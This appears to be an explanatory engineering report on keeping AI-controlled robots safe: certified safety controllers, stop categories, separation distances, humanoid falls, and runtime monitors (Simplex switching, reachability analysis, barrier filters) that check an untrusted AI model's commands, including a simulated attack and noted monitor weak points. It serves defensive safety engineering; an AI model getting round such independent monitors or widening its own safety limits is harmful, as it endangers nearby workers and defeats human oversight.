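ISO 13849-1 has rules for changing safety settings through software, but DGUV explains that they cover only manual changes by authorised people, for instance with a dedicated configuration tool. The rules therefore do not cover fleet software or an AI model that adjusts the protective zone as the robot drives. In a safer design, the safety controller has a few fixed zones that engineers have checked in advance, and it selects one based on the speed it measures with safety-rated sensors.

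The standard does not cover IT security either, but its 2023 edition requires limits on remote access so that nobody can start a dangerous motion from afar while an unnoticed person is near the machine. For industrial arms, ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses on safety settings and communication.

A builder can keep the configuration port off the AI computer's network and require a physical key as well as a password. After installation, the builder records a checksum of the approved settings. At every start, the safety controller compares it with a checksum of the current settings and keeps the motors disabled if they differ. An attacker with full control of the AI computer could still send bad motion commands, but could not widen the limits on them.

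### AI and safety software on one computer

Separate computers add weight, wiring and cost, so some manufacturers want to run the AI model and the safety software on the same edge computer. They then have to show that the AI software cannot disturb the safety software, a property called freedom from interference.

One option is a hypervisor, which can give the AI software and the safety software separate regions of memory. Nesti and colleagues used one in their rover experiment. If the AI software crashes or writes to the wrong address, the safety software continues to run. But the hypervisor then becomes part of the safety function, and its developers must build and verify it accordingly.

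Timing is harder to separate than memory. The safety software and the AI model usually share the connection to the memory chips, and a large model moves a lot of data through it. Suppose a safety task takes 4 milliseconds when it runs alone and has to finish every 10. If the model saturates the memory connection, the task might take 12 milliseconds, even on a processor core that no other program uses. QNX illustrates this competition for memory and processing time with a fictional warehouse robot that runs out of time to compute and makes an emergency stop, but the company gives no measurements. A builder therefore has to measure the longest delay on the actual computer with the AI model under full load.

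Some faults affect both the AI and the safety software, however well the two are separated in software. A failed voltage regulator, clock or memory chip can stop the whole computer, leaving it unable to send a stop command. A separate device must therefore monitor a heartbeat from the safety software and remove motor torque when the heartbeat stops. This device needs its own power supply and clock, because otherwise the same fault could disable it too.

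For a wheeled robot, a separate certified safety controller is usually simpler. DGUV's *Sicherheitsbezogene Anwendungssoftware von Maschinen*, a report on safety software for machines, finds that programming a standard controller for safety typically takes more effort than programming a certified one. A shared computer makes more sense if the safety function needs learned perception, which a small safety controller could not run.

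### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, the best-known product of this kind, on 22 June. According to the company, it combines a computer called IGX Thor, an operating system layer called Halos Core, a link to sensors, and example software for safety functions.

The Thor chip contains a "safety island", a group of processors that monitors the rest of the chip and can run safety software. According to an NVIDIA product brief, the island has its own power rail and clocks, and a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board also monitors for faults. In one configuration, a hypervisor separates Linux, which runs the AI software, from QNX, which runs the safety software. In principle, this design addresses most of the problems of a shared computer.

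The certification status is less clear, because NVIDIA uses "compatible", "capable", "inspected" and "certified" for different parts and sometimes for the same part.

| Part | NVIDIA's claim | What is unfinished or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chip | Meets automotive requirements for random hardware faults at ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels; "compatible" with SIL 2 | TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, was still inspecting IGX Thor for "certification readiness" at launch |
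| Safety island | "Compatible" with SIL 3 | Covered by the same inspection |
| Halos Core | Certified to automotive standards | The press release mentions only an inspection by TÜV SÜD, another certifier; the robotics version is in early access |
| Sensor link | Includes a safety protocol for SIL 2 | TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting it at launch |
| Example software with external cameras | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for one use | Early access, with some features unfit for production |

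NVIDIA says in a technical article that Halos Core is certified. Its product page, *Robotics Safety*, describes the hardware as both "safety certifiable" and "certified", and refers readers to third-party documents for the exact scope. On another page, NVIDIA says that the safety island is "designed to meet" the standards and later that it is "certified to" them. A buyer should ask for the certificate and check which standard, version and configuration it covers. A certificate for road vehicles under ISO 26262 does not establish a PL or SIL for a robot's stop function.

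NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for products that use Halos. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited it, which the president of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says confirms the laboratory's competence and impartiality. But NVIDIA also sells the platform, and manufacturers still need final certification from an outside body. Agility, the first humanoid maker to adopt Halos, had not reached that stage at launch. No outside body appears to have published an assessment of the complete robotics system.

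The laboratory also serves a commercial purpose. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interprets the launch as an attempt to control the route to certification. A manufacturer whose certificate depends on parts NVIDIA has already assessed would find it expensive to switch to another chip.

NVIDIA's main example of a safety application also relaxes a limit. Autonomous forklifts often crawl or stop inside trailers because their scanners mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In the example, fixed cameras and a learned detector monitor the loading area. The system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions when the forklift is inside the trailer and no people are detected in the loading area, and switches them on again when someone enters the area. If the detector misses a worker, the forklift may have no active scanner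 as a backup.

NVIDIA includes a Safety AI Monitor that checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images and restores the onboard functions when it finds either. The monitor would help if a lamp failed, but not if the detector missed someone in an ordinary, clear image. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* introduced it as a preview.

The software passes on only events that meet a high confidence threshold, which reduces false alarms but could make it miss a half-hidden worker. It also discards events that arrive late. If a discarded event was a person entering, the system must not keep treating the area as empty. NVIDIA lets developers change both behaviors.

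The logic that switches the scanner off runs on the safety island, but it depends on a learned detector that runs elsewhere, so the island's rating does not cover the whole function. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 treats selecting an operating mode as a safety function if it enables or disables other safety functions. By the same reasoning, a builder who adopts NVIDIA's example would have to show that the cameras, detector and network together are reliable enough to replace the scanner's protection.

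## Choosing how the robot stops

When a person is in the protective zone, the safety controller's basic response is to remove torque from the motors. This keeps a stationary robot still, but a moving one rolls on. A warehouse robot moving at 2.0 metres per second would coast for 10 metres if only friction slowed it, at 0.2 metres per second squared. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop it in 1 metre. The builder has to decide how the robot slows down, whether its motors keep their power afterwards, and what happens if the braking fails.

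### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2 defines matching functions for motor drives, as listed in Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*.

| Stop category | Drive function | What happens | Motor power at standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Torque disappears at once, and the motor coasts unless a brake stops it | Off |
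| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | The drive brakes the motor, then removes torque | Off |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The drive brakes the motor, then holds it in position | On |

SS2 ends in a safe operating stop (SOS), in which the motor resists outside forces while the drive checks that the motor stays within a small distance of the stopping point. Safely limited speed (SLS) lets the robot keep moving and stops it only if it exceeds a set speed.

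*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) explains that these functions, apart from STO, generally only monitor the motor. The drive's ordinary single-channel control and power electronics do the braking. If these fail, the usual response is STO, and the motor coasts. A robot that must stop quickly even after a drive fault therefore also needs a mechanical brake.

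SS1 has two common versions. SS1-t removes torque after a fixed delay, without checking whether the motor is slowing down. SS1-r monitors the deceleration and removes torque as soon as the motor isn't slowing as it should. Suppose a robot is moving at 2.0 metres per second and uses SS1-t with a one-second delay, but a fault makes the drive accelerate it at 1 metre per second squared instead of braking. The robot would travel 2.5 metres and reach 3.0 metres per second before the drive lost torque. Werner and colleagues consider SS1-r essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tonnes and could break loose if a faulty drive sped them up.

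A power failure can also prevent braking. Some drives can often still bring the machine to a controlled stop because their control electronics run on energy stored in the drive's circuit, which the braking motor replenishes. Others lose control of the motor immediately. A builder of a battery-powered robot should ask the drive manufacturer what happens if the battery disconnects at full speed.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

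An emergency stop begins when a person presses a button. It must work in every operating mode and override all other functions, but it cannot replace the automatic safeguards. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. *Stop categories*, by the drive maker Lenze, also rules out category 2 for emergencies.

A protective stop begins when a safeguard, such as the scanner, detects danger. The motors may stay powered if the robot safely monitors its standstill, so an arm halfway through a precise task can hold its position while someone walks past and then carry on. The European edition of ISO 10218-2 links protective stops and monitored standstill to the legal requirements for an "operational stop", which allow the motors to stay powered under monitoring. It links emergency stops to a separate requirement.

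Restarting after an emergency stop takes two deliberate actions. Resetting the button ends the stop command but must not start any motion, and someone must then give a separate start command. According to Werner and colleagues, the reset must be possible only where the person triggered the stop, so that whoever resets it can check that the danger zone is clear. ISO 13855:2024 also covers where to place reset and restart controls so that nobody can reach them from inside the protected space.

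Requiring a manual reset every time someone crosses an aisle would make a warehouse robot nearly useless. If its product standard allows an automatic restart after a protective stop, sensible conditions are:

- The scanner has shown a clear zone for a set time, and the zone is long enough for the restart speed.
- Nobody can stand in a blind spot, for example beside the forks.
- A person caused the stop. After a fault in the scanner, the drive or the safety controller, someone should inspect the robot first.
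- The motion controller has discarded all commands from before the stop, and the AI model has produced new ones from fresh images.

Without the last condition, the robot could wait ten seconds for a worker to pass and then finish a list of actions planned for a scene that has since changed.

### The separation distance

The stopping formula used earlier covers only the robot's own travel, which is enough for a pallet but not for a person walking towards the robot. ISO 13855 adds the person's movement. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the version for a moving machine when nobody knows which way the person will approach:

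*S* = *KT* + *S*M + *D*DS + *Z*

- *S* is the distance at which the safeguard must react.
- *K* is the person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking. For reaching arms it is 2.0.
- *T* is the time from detection until the robot has stopped, including the reaction time of the safety devices and the braking time. A builder who measures it must use the highest of ten results.
- *S*M is the distance the robot travels during *T*.
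- *D*DS allows for how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it reacts, for example by reaching over a scanner's beam.
- *Z* allows for other uncertainties, such as measurement errors, reflections and weakening brakes.

The robot's travel is

*S*M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*m² + (*a*/2)*t*r²

where *v*₀ is its starting speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*m the braking time, *t*r the reaction time and *a* any acceleration before braking begins. (Pilz's English page calls *d* a "delay", but gives it in units of deceleration.)

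A robot moving at 2.0 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an assumed braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, takes 1.0 second to brake, so *T* is 1.1 seconds. In that time the person walks 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres. If the robot doesn't accelerate before braking, it travels 2.0 × 1.1 − 1.0 = 1.20 metres. The two distances add up to 2.96 metres, before the allowances *D*DS and *Z*.

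| Robot speed | Reaction time | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.10 s | 1.76 m | 1.20 m | 2.96 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.31 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.18 s | 1.89 m | 1.36 m | 3.25 m |

Halving the speed cuts the distance by more than half. The last row uses a slower reaction, which matches the 180-millisecond delay in Negri's overloaded fleet. This adds 29 centimetres because the robot and the person approach each other at 3.6 metres per second.

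An AI model might also be speeding the robot up when someone appears. If the robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during the 0.1-second reaction, it starts braking from 2.1 metres per second, and the distance grows to about 3.15 metres. The formula as Pilz prints it gives only 3.04 metres, because it leaves out the extra speed during braking. A builder should either calculate this case from the actual motion or have the safety controller limit the speed.

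These distances show that the speed limits in Negri's analysis may be too generous. The limits allow the robot to travel at 2.0 metres per second until a person is 2 metres away. To stop in time from there, it would have to brake at about 3.2 metres per second squared, even without allowances. The robot may be able to brake that hard, but a box whose coefficient of friction with the deck is 0.3 starts to slide at 2.9 metres per second squared.

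### What the current edition covers

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added the formula for moving machines when the direction of approach is unknown. The previous edition, ISO 13855:2010, ceased to be valid on 22 November 2024. But ISO 10218-2, published three months later, cites the 2010 edition by date, so that edition still applies to arms installed under ISO 10218-2. ISO 10218-2 also has its own mandatory annex on separation distances for arms. A builder should record which edition and formula each calculation uses.

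The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is based on long practical experience, but ISO 13855:2024 does not cover people who run, jump or fall, or anyone under 14. If a worker ran towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the distance in the first row would rise from 2.96 to 4.5 metres. Where people often run, for example near a loading dock at the end of a shift, the builder needs a larger zone, a slower robot or a barrier.

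### Slowing down first

A robot can often slow down instead of stopping. Suppose it slows from 2.0 to 1.0 metre per second when someone enters an outer zone, and stops only if they come within 1.31 metres. The gap can close by 1.91 metres while the robot reacts and slows, so the outer zone must begin 3.22 metres away. This is only 26 centimetres farther than if the robot stopped directly from full speed, and someone who crosses the aisle 2 metres ahead no longer makes the robot stop.

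The safety controller has to monitor the slowdown as it happens. If it checked the speed only after 0.6 seconds and found the robot still moving at 2.0 metres per second, the gap could already be down to 1.06 metres, and the robot would need 2.96 metres to stop.

### Held loads and trapped people

Removing power suits most industrial arms because their joints have spring-operated brakes. Electricity holds each brake open, so a power failure closes it and the arm stays in position. But the brakes wear out, so Werner and colleagues recommend regular tests in which the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the maximum load torque. They also recommend a test stop from a set speed at least once a year, because worn linings can hold a stationary load and still take too long to stop a moving one.

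Engaging the joint brakes does not keep the gripper closed. A vacuum gripper may drop its box when the pump stops, so it needs a valve or reservoir that holds the vacuum long enough for people to move away. An excavator with a raised load also needs a stop that keeps the load from falling.

Brakes can also keep an arm pressed against someone it has trapped. The builder must therefore provide a way to free a person without restoring normal operation, and both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving a robot without drive power. Releasing a brake by hand may drop the arm onto the person, so staff need to know which joint to release and how to support the arm first. They should practise this before an accident.

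### Robots that can fall

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that a category 0 stop could do more harm than the hazard that triggered it if the robot is a humanoid. The stop cuts power, so a walking humanoid can neither catch itself nor lower itself under control. FORT sells safety products for robots, and the article contains no measurements, but the mechanics are undisputed. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, was still a committee draft in mid-2026.

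The standard drive functions do not solve this problem, because they respond to most faults by removing torque. A humanoid has 30 or more axes, according to Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, and losing torque in one leg joint may make it fall. If each of 30 drives shut down needlessly once every ten years, and any one shutdown caused a fall, the robot would fall every four months on average. Its builder therefore has to coordinate the drives so that a fault in one triggers a planned response from the others.

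Four measures can reduce the risk:

| Measure | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled crouching | Balance controller, joint drives and battery | Takes time, and the robot needs clear space |
| Supported stance | A frame, rail or wide base that can carry the robot | Only available in certain places or postures |
| Keeping people out of the fall zone | A fence, or a scanner and safety controller | Rules out close work with people |
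| Reduced speed | A safety-rated speed limit | Does little to reduce the force of a fall |

Controlled crouching works like a category 1 stop. The robot lowers itself into a posture that is stable without power, and then the drives remove torque. If a 90-kilogram robot tips over from a crouch and its centre of mass drops by 0.3 metres, the fall releases about 265 joules, compared with about 700 for the 0.8-metre drop from standing. Crouching also takes time, so the robot must start while people are still far enough away. Suppose a stationary humanoid 1.7 metres tall reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 2 seconds to crouch. Someone walking towards it covers 3.36 metres in that time, so the robot must begin when the person is still 5.06 metres away to finish before they are within 1.7 metres, a distance equal to its height. If someone is already beside the robot, it may be safer for it to stay standing,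 still and powered, than to crouch.

A supported stance is more dependable if the support can hold the robot's full weight. A humanoid clipped to an overhead rail can lose power as safely as an arm with brakes. Standing on both feet is not enough, because most humanoids would fold at the knees without torque.

Keeping people out of the fall zone has the best practical support, because it doesn't depend on the robot's balance and Agility's robots already work inside a cage. The ISO 13855 formula doesn't give the size of this zone, because the standard excludes falls under gravity, so the builder has to work it out from the robot's height, its reach, the objects it carries and how far it might stumble. The main objection is commercial. An interviewee in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that mobile robots achieve safety mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid's value lies in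 touching things.

Reducing the robot's speed shortens its stopping distance and may give the balance controller more time to recover from a stumble, but the distance can still be considerable. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for a legged robot, tells users to assume up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. If such a stop took one second, a person walking towards the robot would cover another 1.6 metres.

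Evidence that a humanoid can lower itself safely after a fault is much weaker. In *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, Synapticon proposes larger "fall zones" and active stabilisation that continues "even in the event of power loss or primary AI malfunction". Its *Humanoid Safety Technical Talk* also promotes active damping, which is meant to prevent collapse. These designs are plausible, but Synapticon sells such technology, so a buyer should ask for test results with a failed joint, a flat battery and a crashed balance computer. Sárosi found that recent research emphasises fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls. That direction is sensible, but a builder can't get a failure rate for a safety calculation from a research trend.

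### The harm done by unnecessary stops

Every stop carries some risk. Hard braking can throw a load off the forks, and a robot that halts in a doorway may block an escape route. Bivans also warns of mechanical strain and lost working time. If each robot at a site with 100 robots stopped needlessly twice per shift, and a worker took three minutes to restart it each time, the site would lose ten robot-hours per shift and workers would walk up to stopped machines 200 times.

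Frequent hard stops can also wear out the parts meant for emergencies. German test principles for one type of emergency brake require it to withstand 1,000,000 operations under static load but only 2,000 under dynamic load, according to Werner and colleagues. A brake that stopped a moving machine 50 times a day would reach the required 2,000 operations in 40 days.

Bivans recommends that robots respond in stages, by slowing down, rerouting or pausing before making an emergency stop. He also recommends that each robot check with a site-wide controller before entering a crowded zone. Both measures should reduce hard stops, but robots still need a final stop that works without the network or the AI model.

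### A procedure for choosing the stop

1. Find out what happens without power, for every posture, slope and load the robot will encounter. Start with calculations, then test with a dummy load or a safety harness. If nothing falls, tips or rolls, removing torque can be the final state.
2. If a load could fall, add brakes, valves or a gripper that holds without power. If the robot itself could fall, provide a support or a posture that is stable without power. Until one of these works reliably, keep people out of the fall zone.
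3. Calculate the separation distance for a coasting stop. If it is too long, use SS1-r. Use SS2 where the robot has to hold its position and a loss of torque would not endanger anyone.
4. Assume that the drive, motion controller or balance controller fails during the stop. If coasting or falling would then injure someone, add a mechanical brake or an independent controller with its own power supply. If neither is practical, separate the robot from people with a barrier.
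5. Consider a person already in contact with the robot. Decide whether it should hold still, relax its grip or back away a short distance, and provide a way to free the person if the power or the controller is gone. Backing away is reasonable only if the robot can tell which direction releases the pressure.
6. Choose the emergency stop separately. It has to end with the power off, so a humanoid needs a category 1 stop that first reaches a support or a stable posture. If the controller for this movement may have failed, people have to stay out of the fall zone even when they press the button, which means placing buttons outside it or giving staff a wireless one.
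7. Add a slower speed or a pause as an earlier response, then count how often each type of stop occurs in normal work. Frequent hard stops usually mean that the outer zone is too short or that the AI model keeps planning routes too close to people.

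## Checking each proposed motion before it reaches the motors

A check on each command can correct many motions that are too fast or too close to people before the safety-rated scanner has to stop the robot. The check usually runs on the motion controller or the edge computer and compares the proposed command with the robot's position, speed and surroundings.

The safety check should examine each command individually. A check that approves only whole chunks of actions can hardly respond to a hand that enters the workspace halfway through a chunk, as Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) note in *VLPSA*.

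Simplex switching transfers control to a simpler controller when a command would bring the robot too close to a state from which it could not recover. Reachability analysis calculates everywhere the robot could go. Control barrier functions change the command just enough to keep the robot safe.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A Simplex monitor lets the AI model drive only as long as the fallback controller could still bring the robot to safety. The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region. (Control engineers speak of a region of attraction if the fallback steers the machine towards a steady state.)

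Suppose the fallback brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and the robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second towards a wall 0.5 metres away. It needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it can still recover. But if the monitor approves another 0.1 seconds at this speed, the robot travels 0.12 metres and has only 0.38 metres left. The monitor therefore has to test where the robot will be at the next check:

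1. Read the robot's state and the AI model's proposed command.
2. Predict the state at the next check if the robot carries out this command.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, pass the command on.
4. If it isn't, give control to the fallback.
5. Return control to the AI model only when the robot is well inside the region.

The last step is a form of hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching over and switching back. Without it, a robot at the edge of the region could alternate between the two controllers many times a second.

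### The Sant'Anna experiments

Nesti and colleagues, at the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, tested two switching rules, one on a motor-driven pendulum and one on a rover. For the pendulum, they ran the monitor and fallback on one processor core under a real-time operating system, and the neural network on three cores under Linux.

Two angles and two angular speeds describe the pendulum's state, *x*. An ellipsoid approximates the recoverable region, so the monitor only has to calculate one number, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The number is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control to the network below 0.1. The calculation took less than 0.4 microseconds. When someone pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability, but the fallback brought it back and the network resumed.

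This monitor tested only the current state. The researchers explain that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the next state, but they left the prediction out to save computing time. They expected the ellipsoid to cover only part of the true recoverable region, which would leave some margin. When they varied the parameters of their simulated pendulum by 5%, they found no unrecoverable state at the ellipsoid's edge. This result supports the design, but sampling can miss an unrecoverable state between the samples.

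The rover ran on a smaller board, with two cores for each side. Ten times a second, the safe side reduced the laser scan to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to the left and right. These distances determined how much of the network's command reached the motors.

| Nearest obstacle | What the rover does |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Follows the network's command |
| In zone 1 | Drives at no more than 1.5 metres per second |
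| In zone 2 | Drives at no more than 1.0 metre per second |
| In zone 3 | Stops until an operator acknowledges the stop |

The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. In a sample run, the rover completed a 20-metre course with two turns without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 metres per second, the zones limited the speed near the walls and the rover still finished.

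The side zones are a weak point. The researchers kept them small because larger ones would have caused needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that this is acceptable because the network cannot command more than 1 metre per second, but their simulated attack removes that limit. A monitor should not depend on a limit that only the untrusted side enforces. The study also describes individual runs, so it gives no failure rate.

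### Choosing between several fallback controllers

A single fallback controller may not suit every situation. For example, a slow controller may recover from larger errors than a fast one but take longer. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) described a Simplex monitor that can choose between several fallback controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They tested it on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

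They used two versions of a standard path-following controller as fallbacks, with desired speeds of 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. Before operation, they calculated each version's recoverable region for many ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the regions for the matching range. It passes on the AI model's command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. After a takeover, it can switch to the faster fallback once that one can recover too.

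With an exact model of the robot, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. In 1,000 simulated runs of each of four setups, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the physical robot, one step was far too short. The table combines results from three circular paths, with both fallbacks working together and with injected faults.

| Prediction time | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
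|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 43 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.58 m |

The calculation left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot took longer to recover than the model predicted. The longer prediction time compensates for this, but it was found by trial, so the proof for the simplified model doesn't cover the physical robot. Across all setups, the 0.75-second prediction had no violations in 70 interventions, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 4% per intervention.

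With a 0.5-second prediction, each fallback controller kept the robot within the limit on its own, but the pair did not when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. In the exact simulation, a path-following controller with its steering reversed stood in for a faulty AI model. The pair let the robot stray an average of 0.44 metres before a takeover, compared with about 0.40 for a single fallback, which is a small gain for the added complexity.

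A neural network then drove an urban route three times, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. The fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. In the tests on circular paths, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average. A builder has to plan for the worst case, which was 4.13 milliseconds out of a 50-millisecond control period.

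### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every future position the robot could reach within stated limits on sensor error, braking and outside disturbances, whereas a simple prediction gives only one. If the robot would touch an obstacle in any of the reachable positions, the monitor rejects the command.

Suppose an AI model asks the warehouse robot to hold 1.2 metres per second for another 0.5 seconds, after which it could brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. A single prediction gives

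1.2 × 0.5 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) = 1.05 metres

so an obstacle at 1.2 metres seems far enough away. But if the robot's position could be wrong by 0.05 metres, its speed could be 1.3 metres per second and its brakes might manage only 1.4 metres per second squared, the farthest point it could reach is

0.05 + 1.3 × 0.5 + 1.3² / (2 × 1.4) = 1.30 metres

The monitor should refuse the command, because the robot might hit the obstacle.

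The calculation is harder for a robot that turns. Its possible positions form a curved region, which a program usually encloses in a simpler shape, such as a box, that includes places the robot cannot reach. Each step of the calculation starts from the whole previous box, so the excess can grow. This "wrapping effect" makes the monitor intervene too early. More exact shapes reduce the excess but take longer to compute.

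Another method works backwards from a collision to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it. Engineers often do this on a grid before the robot operates, but the grid grows quickly with the number of quantities needed to describe the robot. With 100 values for each quantity, three quantities require a million grid points and six require a trillion.

Jäger's team therefore did most of the reachability analysis in advance, so the robot only had to look up the results while driving. This lets the robot respond quickly, but only in conditions the analysis covered.

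### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, gives each state a number that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle at distance *d*, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − 0.5

The barrier condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The gain, *γ*, determines how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If it drives straight at a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at the same rate, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. Substituting this into the condition gives

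*v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5)

With a gain of 1 per second and a distance of 1.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 metre per second. If the AI model proposes 1.8 metres per second, the safety filter reduces it to 1.0, but it passes 0.8 unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1.0 metre and to zero at 0.5 metres. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its remaining distance to the 0.5-metre boundary every 0.7 seconds and never crosses it.

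A filter for a robot that can also move sideways searches for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Suppose such a robot is at the same distance and the AI model proposes 1.8 metres per second at 45 degrees to the obstacle, which is 1.27 towards it and 1.27 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 1.0 and keeps the sideways speed, so the robot passes the obstacle without stopping. For many robots this search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

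The filter depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor reports 1.5 metres but the true distance is 1.0, the filter permits 1.0 metre per second when only 0.5 is safe. If the error persists, the robot stops only when the measured distance reaches 0.5 metres, when it is already touching the obstacle. A builder who knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres can subtract 0.5 metres from each measurement before the filter uses it, and the filter then gives the correct limit.

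Such errors also occur in experiments. *VLSA* (2025), which describes a barrier filter for robot arms, attributes its remaining collisions to perception, not to the control logic. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that learn what is unsafe. The filters worked more reliably when given the true state of the scene than when given camera images and language, and the image-based versions still had high collision rates in two tasks.

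### Adding braking limits and delay

The simple condition assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 1.8 metres per second and braking at 1.6 metres per second squared needs 1.01 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, it has only 1.0 metre before the boundary, so the filter should have acted earlier.

With braking deceleration *a* and delay *τ*, the robot can stop in time only if

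*vτ* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d* − 0.5

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*a*(*d* − 0.5))

The table compares this limit with the simple one, again for braking at 1.6 metres per second squared.

| Distance to obstacle | Simple barrier, gain 1 per second | Braking, no delay | Braking, 0.25 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.50 m/s | 1.26 m/s | 0.93 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.79 m/s | 1.43 m/s |
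| 3.5 m | 3.00 m/s | 3.10 m/s | 2.72 m/s |

The filter should apply the lower of the first and last limits. The simple barrier is stricter close to the obstacle, but at 3.5 metres it allows 3.0 metres per second, which is too fast for a robot with this delay. With a gain of 2 per second, the simple barrier allows too high a speed anywhere beyond 0.9 metres.

Engineers can also build the braking distance into the barrier function:

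*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/2*a*

The barrier condition then limits the robot's acceleration, *u*, instead of its speed:

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

When the robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second and is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 0.69 and the acceleration limit is −0.5 metres per second squared, so the robot must already be braking. At the boundary, where *h* is zero, the limit is −*a*, or full braking. The condition therefore never requires more braking than the robot can deliver, as long as the obstacle stands still and the robot starts inside the safe region. To allow for delay, the builder also subtracts the distance the robot travels before the command takes effect.

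### When no safe command exists

If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the distance shrinks by that much even when the robot stands still. The simple condition becomes

*v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5) − 1.6

At 1.5 metres the limit is −0.6, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a second person approaches from behind at the same speed and distance, the robot would also have to drive forwards at 0.6. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation has no solution.

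The builder has to decide in advance what the robot does next. For a wheeled robot, stopping is usually best. The robot should respond the same way if the solver runs out of time. Repeating the last command would be dangerous, because the filter approved it for a different situation.

A predictive safety filter deals with this problem by always keeping a plan that brings the robot to a safe state, such as a standstill. In each cycle, it searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the AI model's proposal, respects the robot's limits and ends in a safe state. The robot carries out only the first command, then the filter searches again. If it finds no new sequence in time, the robot follows the rest of the previous one, which still ends safely. This works only if the filter's model of the robot is accurate and nobody moves faster than the plan allowed for. The filter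 also needs more computation than a barrier filter, because it optimises over many future steps.

### Filters on robots with vision-language-action models

Barrier filters can prevent collisions on real robots, but they can also make the robot fail its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a Franka arm and two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. A camera located the obstacle, and the filter kept the arm's gripper away from it. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 runs.

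| Model and setup | Runs without collision | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no filter | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| π0.5 with filter | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| π0.5 with filter and varied training | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5 with filter and obstacle training | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, no filter | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| GR00T with filter | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| GR00T with filter and varied training | 100% | 75% | 70% |
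| GR00T with filter and obstacle training | 100% | 75% | 90% |

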